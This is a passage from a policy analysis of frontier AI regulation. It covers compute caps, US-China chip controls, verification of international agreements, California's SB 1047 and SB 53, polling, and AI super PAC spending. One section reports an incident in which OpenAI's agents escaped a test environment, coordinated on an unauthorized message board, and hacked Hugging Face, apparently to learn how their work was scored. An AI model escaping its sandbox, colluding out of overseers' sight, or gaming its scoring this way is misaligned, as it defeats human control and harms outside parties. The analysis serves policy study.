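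Suppose a US compute cap lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 20 points. The cap would be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the Chinese lead. Nobody knows the real figures, so people with different guesses can reasonably disagree. Any estimate of how much a cap reduces the risk must also account for catastrophes that Chinese developers might cause. If they would build the same dangerous model a year later, the cap would mostly postpone the risk, although safety researchers could use that year.

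A large American lead can also be an argument for domestic rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an international agreement might not be necessary if export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved that lead. The federal government could then control frontier development through domestic law, at least for a while.

But people who want stricter export controls so that the United States can slow down rarely specify how large its lead over China must be. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who held this view, and none gave a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing makes people mistake China's ambitions for achievements. The fear has some basis, given how quickly Moonshot's models improved at hacking. Still, if no lead is ever large enough, the race argument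 would rule out a cap whatever the evidence.

### What China requires of its own developers

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States in some respects, but mainly to control what the public sees. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Regulators had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

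The assessment covers content in detail. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of privacy. These tests could catch some dangerous information, but they were not designed to test whether a model can escape its developer's control.

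Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video with both a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden marker in the file. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a general article on AI, which promises support for research and computing infrastructure as well as better risk monitoring. The government had planned a comprehensive AI law but left it out of its 2025 legislative programme. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses loss of control but is not binding.

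None of these rules limits training compute or sets a compute threshold. The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer their models to the public, so a laboratory could train a model of any size and use it in-house without having to register it under those measures. California's requirements for developers are stricter than China's in this respect.

No Chinese law would slow Chinese developers if American developers had to stop. But China's leaders could impose a limit quickly if they wanted one, because they don't need an opposition party's votes. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Companies may also restrain themselves in small ways. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's hacking score from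 90.5% to 81%. Neither example suggests that Beijing would match an American cap without getting something in return.

### Limits on chips and rented compute

The United States already limits foreign developers' access to compute through export controls, which require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China and many other places. The administration loosened these controls in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers.

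Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all of them matched an H100 and worked as one cluster, they could complete 10^26 operations in a little over three days. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. Bessent blamed a lack of Chinese orders. The approvals show how easily an administration can relax export controls, even though these chips have not reached China.

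Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and other countries, where data centres grew to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department's interim rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another listed country, such as Russia or Iran. The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary as Chinese.

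The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

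At 40% of their rated speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete 10^25 operations and more than ten years to complete 10^26. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months. The rule is thus the closest thing to a compute cap in current US law, though it restricts the supply of computing power instead of banning training. Because the limit applies to speed, a company willing to wait could still complete a large run, but its rivals would have more advanced models by then.

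A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among data centres that share computing tasks, because their capacity is counted together. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad. If a data centre later starts providing more than the limit to a Chinese customer, it needs permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to give enough information as a warning sign.

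The rule has weaknesses. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, so a friendly administration could approve large rentals, as it approved large sales. It also repealed a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government never enforced that rule, but a developer that sends weights abroad can save the recipient the entire cost of training.

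A court might also ask whether Congress gave Commerce this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to tell companies that export rules did not cover computing services, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. Commerce now says a 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. It can argue that it is regulating the chips, which it clearly has the authority to do, but its earlier advice will help any company that sues.

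### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress could remove the legal doubt by writing the limits into statute. Lau and colleagues report that the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence bill, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Lawmakers have also circulated language from the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to restrict exports of chipmaking machines as tightly as the United States does.

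Another candidate, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply, but this would only make the chip seem farther away.

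Location checks could reveal that chips sold to Malaysia had moved to China, as long as nobody extracted the secret keys. They would not show who was using the chips or for what. Chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia would pass every location check, which is why the November rule also requires information about customers. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, so some location checks may happen without a law.

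These measures are easier to pass than a domestic cap. They mostly burden Chinese developers, who have no representation in Congress, and chipmakers, whose political position weakened after allegations that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce already has an export control office, so Congress does not have to create a regulator. The measures also meet Trump's condition that rules must not put the United States behind China. A domestic cap would burden American companies and, if the race argument is right, help China.

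Support for chip controls is weak evidence of support for limiting compute in general, because many members of Congress want Chinese developers to have less compute so that American ones can stay ahead while building as fast as possible. But the controls weaken the practical objection that compute use would be too hard to monitor under a cap. If a data centre in Malaysia can measure the computing power it rents to each customer and find out who owns that customer, a data centre in Ohio could do the same.

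### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced that they had established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on these steps, and *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives nearly the same account. Both accounts put the next round of the dialogue in November.

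The fact sheet does not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The channel could still be useful. If AI agents attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. But neither country promised to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for keeping AI under human control.

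Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Most of the meeting's results were announced orally. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not start major military operations without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

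| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Written, in both countries' announcements |
| September | A channel for AI incidents | Written, in both countries' announcements |
| November | "Joint guardrails" | Spoken, by Trump |
| November | A person involved in major military decisions | Spoken, by Bessent |

An oral promise is easier to deny and harder to check than a written one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its written summary. None of the 2026 commitments mentions training compute.

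### What an agreed cap would count

An internationally agreed compute cap would answer the race argument, because Chinese developers would have to slow down too. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act calls for international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that under an ideal agreement, each system might be approved on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that it is safe to build. Researchers do not yet understand AI well enough to judge such arguments reliably, so the paper uses limits on training compute as a stand-in.

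Researchers disagree widely about where the limit should be. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four give numbers. Their lead authors are Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | No figure |
| Al Ramiah | 10^25 operations | No figure | No figure |
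| Miotti | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^19 operations per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^20 operations per second |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run at Scher's limit would cost about $1.4 million, and one at Miotti's or Aguirre's about $1.4 billion. Scher's limit would forbid repeating the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a model China already has. Scher also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, which would make it harder to improve released models step by step.

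The limits on cluster speed are meant to stop a country from breaking the agreement quickly. Miotti's limit is the speed of roughly 10,000 H100s. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster of that size would need about eight years to reach 10^27 operations, so inspectors would have years to notice a violation. A cluster at Aguirre's limit would need less than ten months.

### How inspectors would check

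Nuclear inspectors check that a country uses its declared sites as it says and has no undeclared ones. Inspectors of an AI agreement would have to do the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six largely independent methods, so that a country would have to defeat several of them to cheat. The methods include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to chips, and programmes that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection.

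To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals. They would then choose some of the stretches between copies at random, repeat them on computers they trusted, and compare the results with the saved copies. If a developer had falsified 100 of 1,000 stretches, inspectors who repeated 30 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false stretch (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96).

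A developer would not want a foreign inspector to learn how its model works. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data, might eventually help. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that existing versions do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. It also says that some of the devices needed for verification do not exist yet or have not been rigorously tested. A monitoring device that worked in a laboratory might fail if a government had months to tamper with it.

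Undeclared sites are probably the harder problem, especially under a stricter cap. A country would need almost 100,000 H100s and about 140 megawatts of power to complete 10^27 operations in ten months, and satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal a site that large. It would need fewer than 100 chips to complete 10^24 operations in the same time, and those could fit in an ordinary office building. As algorithms improved, the parties would have to lower the cap, and their inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites. Records of every advanced chip sold would help, but some chips have already been smuggled, and China is making more of its own.

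Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Those inspectors could measure a missile as it left the factory, but the same AI chip can run a shopping website or train a banned model. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need to see a data centre's records as well as monitor its gates.

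Trump would have to negotiate such an agreement, and a formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. China would probably ask for looser chip controls in return for accepting inspectors and a limit on its own developers. If the permanent ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act becomes law, a president would need Congress's approval to offer the most advanced chips.

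## What decides which government acts

An AI agreement with China would need consent from more people than any domestic rule would. This suggests that governments regulate frontier AI when few people can stop them, but the record only partly supports that explanation. Other possible explanations are party control, public opinion, the industry's money and consent, alarming incidents, and whether a government can enforce rules on the companies.

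### Veto players and party control

Whether a government acts depends more on how much its veto players disagree than on how many it has. California and the federal government each have two legislative chambers and an executive with a veto, but only California has passed a frontier safety law. One party controls both chambers and the governorship in California, and, unlike the US Senate, the state Senate can pass most bills without a 60% vote to end debate. The EU has many more veto players than the United Kingdom, yet only the EU has a binding AI law.

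Party control fits the American cases better. All three states with frontier safety laws had Democratic governors and legislatures when they acted. But Utah Republicans supported a frontier bill in committee before the White House opposed it, so the pattern may reflect Trump's influence over Republican legislators as much as their own views. Democratic control does not guarantee a law either, since a Democratic governor vetoed California's first attempt.

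The midterms will provide a better test of how much party control matters. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships. If the effect is as large as it seems, some of those six states should pass frontier AI laws in the next two years.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53

California's two frontier bills make a useful comparison because the veto players and the party in control stayed the same. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, Democratic legislatures passed both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The legislature was not the obstacle in either year. The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and SB 53 passed 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

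The content changed a great deal. The table uses the final version of each bill.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
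| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who rent enough compute to train a covered model | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Normally within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million |

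SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information and keep their promises. SB 53 also dropped the requirement that cloud companies identify large customers. For a model that cost $140 million in chip rental, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $14 million to $1 million.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, and the second bill's lighter duties explain this more convincingly than his stated reasons for the veto. His veto message objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and exempts developers with lower revenue from most of its duties.

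They also made the bill easier for companies to accept. In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that SB 1047 would slow progress and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. A trade group representing Amazon, Google and Meta warned that it would "hamstring innovation". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote only that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

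Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, though it still preferred federal rules. OpenAI opposed the bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Newsom therefore did not need the whole industry's consent to sign it, but he probably needed enough support to answer the charge that he was driving away California's most valuable companies. A leading developer's endorsement helped him do so.

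The third change was an expert report, published in June 2025 by a group of advisers Newsom had announced when he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as building on the report's recommendations. The report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which SB 53 includes in some form. It gave Newsom a reason to sign a frontier AI bill without admitting that the veto had been a mistake.

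But the report also supported outside assessment, which SB 53 does not require, so the legislature adopted only part of the experts' advice. Winshell says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill. Cuéllar later joined Singer, Ziosi and others in writing the Carnegie report that urges California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

National politics had changed too. In 2024 OpenAI could cite Biden's reporting order as evidence that Washington was dealing with frontier AI. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the order and the Senate had refused to block state laws, so California had less reason to wait.

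Two bills are too few to show how much each change mattered, but New York offers a partial check. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to replace most of it with terms close to California's, including penalties a tenth of the original size. Hochul and Newsom both accepted disclosure requirements after resisting a duty to prevent harm. Hochul had no equivalent of Newsom's expert group, which suggests that a report from such a group helps but is not essential.

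### What the polls measure

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of US adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

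People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily want a compute cap. YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They generally wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. A cap would slow AI down, but it might also prevent the United States from outpacing China.

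Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025 (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The margin of error was three points, so the first three are practically tied. Opinion may have shifted since the hacks of 2026, but in the September AP-NORC poll about 4 in 10 adults still trusted neither party on AI.

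The November exit polls show that the subject influenced votes. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring reports what appears to be the same combined 56%, but for "AI and data centers". If the question combined the two, the answers don't show whether a voter fears superintelligence or a higher electricity bill. Voters were more concerned about the economy, high costs, corruption and the state of democracy than about either AI or data centres.

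In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Asked to explain in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. That is a fifth of the opponents if the percentages are shares of everyone surveyed (13 ÷ 65), or about one in eight if they are shares of the opponents.

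Concern about data centres is weak evidence of support for a cap on training. A cap would not make existing data centres quieter, and sites that only run chatbots also need water and power. Some opponents would presumably accept the same building in another county. Concern about data centres does overlap with concern about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres. Campaigners for a cap can try to win over those voters, but they cannot assume their support.

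Public opinion has had the most direct effect where people could vote on a rule themselves, as with local ballot measures to restrict data centres. On frontier safety, voters have to rely on representatives, whom they also judge on prices, health care and other issues.

### What AI money bought in 2026

Two networks of super PACs supported opposite approaches to AI. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table's totals and results come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

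| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker with a lower count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals may include spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor.

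Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but the difference is weak evidence of their influence because many of Leading the Future's candidates ran in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed election filings and found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may therefore have helped defeat a prominent supporter of AI regulation without getting a member of Congress who favors less of it.

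Its other major spending was less successful. Groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Its candidate for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds, won and then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

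These results show that money could not make deregulation popular, but it may still help block legislation. NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill more easily than supporters can pass one. An industry group that wants to block a bill needs a sympathetic president or 41 senators, and it can seek support from members it helped elect. Spending may also discourage legislators from proposing strict rules, which election results cannot reveal.

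Industry also influences state AI policy, as the veto of California's SB 1047 shows. But companies have fewer chances to block a bill in a state than at the federal level, so they more often end up negotiating its contents.

### What followed the Hugging Face hack

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later examined the incident. They found that more than 1,200 agents meant to work independently had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how their work was scored, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens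 OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models.

In Congress, the hack led to bills but no law. Two days after its disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran cited the hack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to WLRN, another bipartisan pair, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, cited it in September in support of the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have federal experts write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Crowell & Moring lists two other bills that would let people sue the operators and developers of agents over hacking.

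The FRONTIER Act arrived on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, but the hack did not cause it. Its main provisions had appeared in the June draft, and Jay Obernolte said it had been "a long time in the making", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. The hack gave the bill's sponsors a better argument for passing it. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation in September and demanded documents from OpenAI, which he could do as a subcommittee chair without a Senate vote.

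California's new safety law, SB 53, did not help much. Pho reports that state officials said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold, so the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, might have required a report, because it counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener now says the veto was a mistake.

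In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covered conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face hack, but probably not an agent that escaped its controls and stayed on OpenAI's own servers. The request shows how an incident can change a company's position. After the hack, OpenAI had a reason to show that it supported some regulation, and a narrow amendment would place little burden on it.

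On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November. They had to consider placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, requiring a tested "kill switch", and counting more losses of control as reportable incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order put no new duties on developers, and changing SB 53's definition of an incident will require another statute. Newsom also signed two audit laws that month, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the hack.

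California Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws to subpoena OpenAI at the end of September and sue it on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and engaging in unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the lawsuit, he calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The European Commission also used existing powers when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The White House chose a voluntary accord. New York and Illinois had enacted their frontier AI laws before the hack became public.

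The governments that acted quickly were therefore those whose officials already had the authority. New legislation usually takes longer, but an incident worse than the Hugging Face hack can speed it up if a bill is ready. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years on a drug bill when Americans learned in July 1962 that thalidomide, a sedative sold abroad, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress strengthened the drug laws by October. The Hugging Face hack injured nobody, so Congress was under less pressure to act, and senators had not agreed on a bill.

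### How one state's rule spreads

A government can regulate only companies within its legal reach, and California is unusually well placed because, according to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies have their headquarters there. But a headquarters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to act. Illinois was able to pass a frontier law because developers sell to its residents. Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, and the United Kingdom, home to Google DeepMind, have no such law. Congress can reach all the American developers and has not acted either.

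California sued one of its two largest AI companies, even though its dependence on the industry might discourage regulation. AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, and their growth helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state can probably risk such a lawsuit because moving thousands of researchers would be expensive, and a developer that left would still have to follow California law to sell there.

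The Brussels effect has an American counterpart, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect". Even a small state's rule can spread nationwide. In 2016 Vermont required labels on food with genetically modified ingredients, and General Mills decided to label its products nationwide because separate packaging for Vermont would have cost too much.

Disclosure requirements are especially likely to have effects outside the state that passes them. When a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people in Ohio can read it too. Confidential reports are different, since California's emergency office has no duty to share them with Ohio. Whistleblower protections and penalties also depend on each state's law.

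States also copy one another, as New York and Illinois did. Before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, MultiState (2025) suggested that similar laws in California and New York could better withstand federal preemption attempts. Similar laws give officials in more states a reason to defend the same rules.

### When state laws speed up or delay a federal one

State laws that are expensive to follow or conflict with each other can push Congress to act. Vermont's labelling rule took effect on 1 July 2016, and President Obama signed a federal law that displaced it by the end of that month. Food companies had lobbied hard for a national standard and got one that let them put some of the information behind a scannable code.

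State laws that are similar and inexpensive to follow can reduce the pressure for a federal law. California's 2002 law requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data was the first of its kind, and by 2018 all 50 states had one. Congress has considered national versions for two decades without passing a general one. Companies complained about the differences between state laws but adapted to them, and legislators disagreed about how much state law a national law should override.

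Frontier AI currently looks more like the second case. The three state laws are similar, their costs are modest for companies of this size, and preemption divides the supporters of a federal bill. Members of Congress can also reason that California is dealing with the problem.

State laws have still made a federal one easier to write. The FRONTIER Act borrows from SB 53, which Wiener has recommended as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast. He can argue for it in Congress from January, when he takes the House seat of Nancy Pelosi, who opposed SB 1047. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, also won a House seat. Public First helped both candidates. Both know from experience which provisions companies will fight and which they will accept, though as House members they don't add votes in the Senate.

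The balance could shift if state rules become stricter or less alike. A California law that put verifiers inside AI labs, for example, would cost developers far more than SB 53 does. Companies would then have more reason to press Congress for a federal ceiling on state rules, but states that had just passed stronger rules would have more to lose from one.
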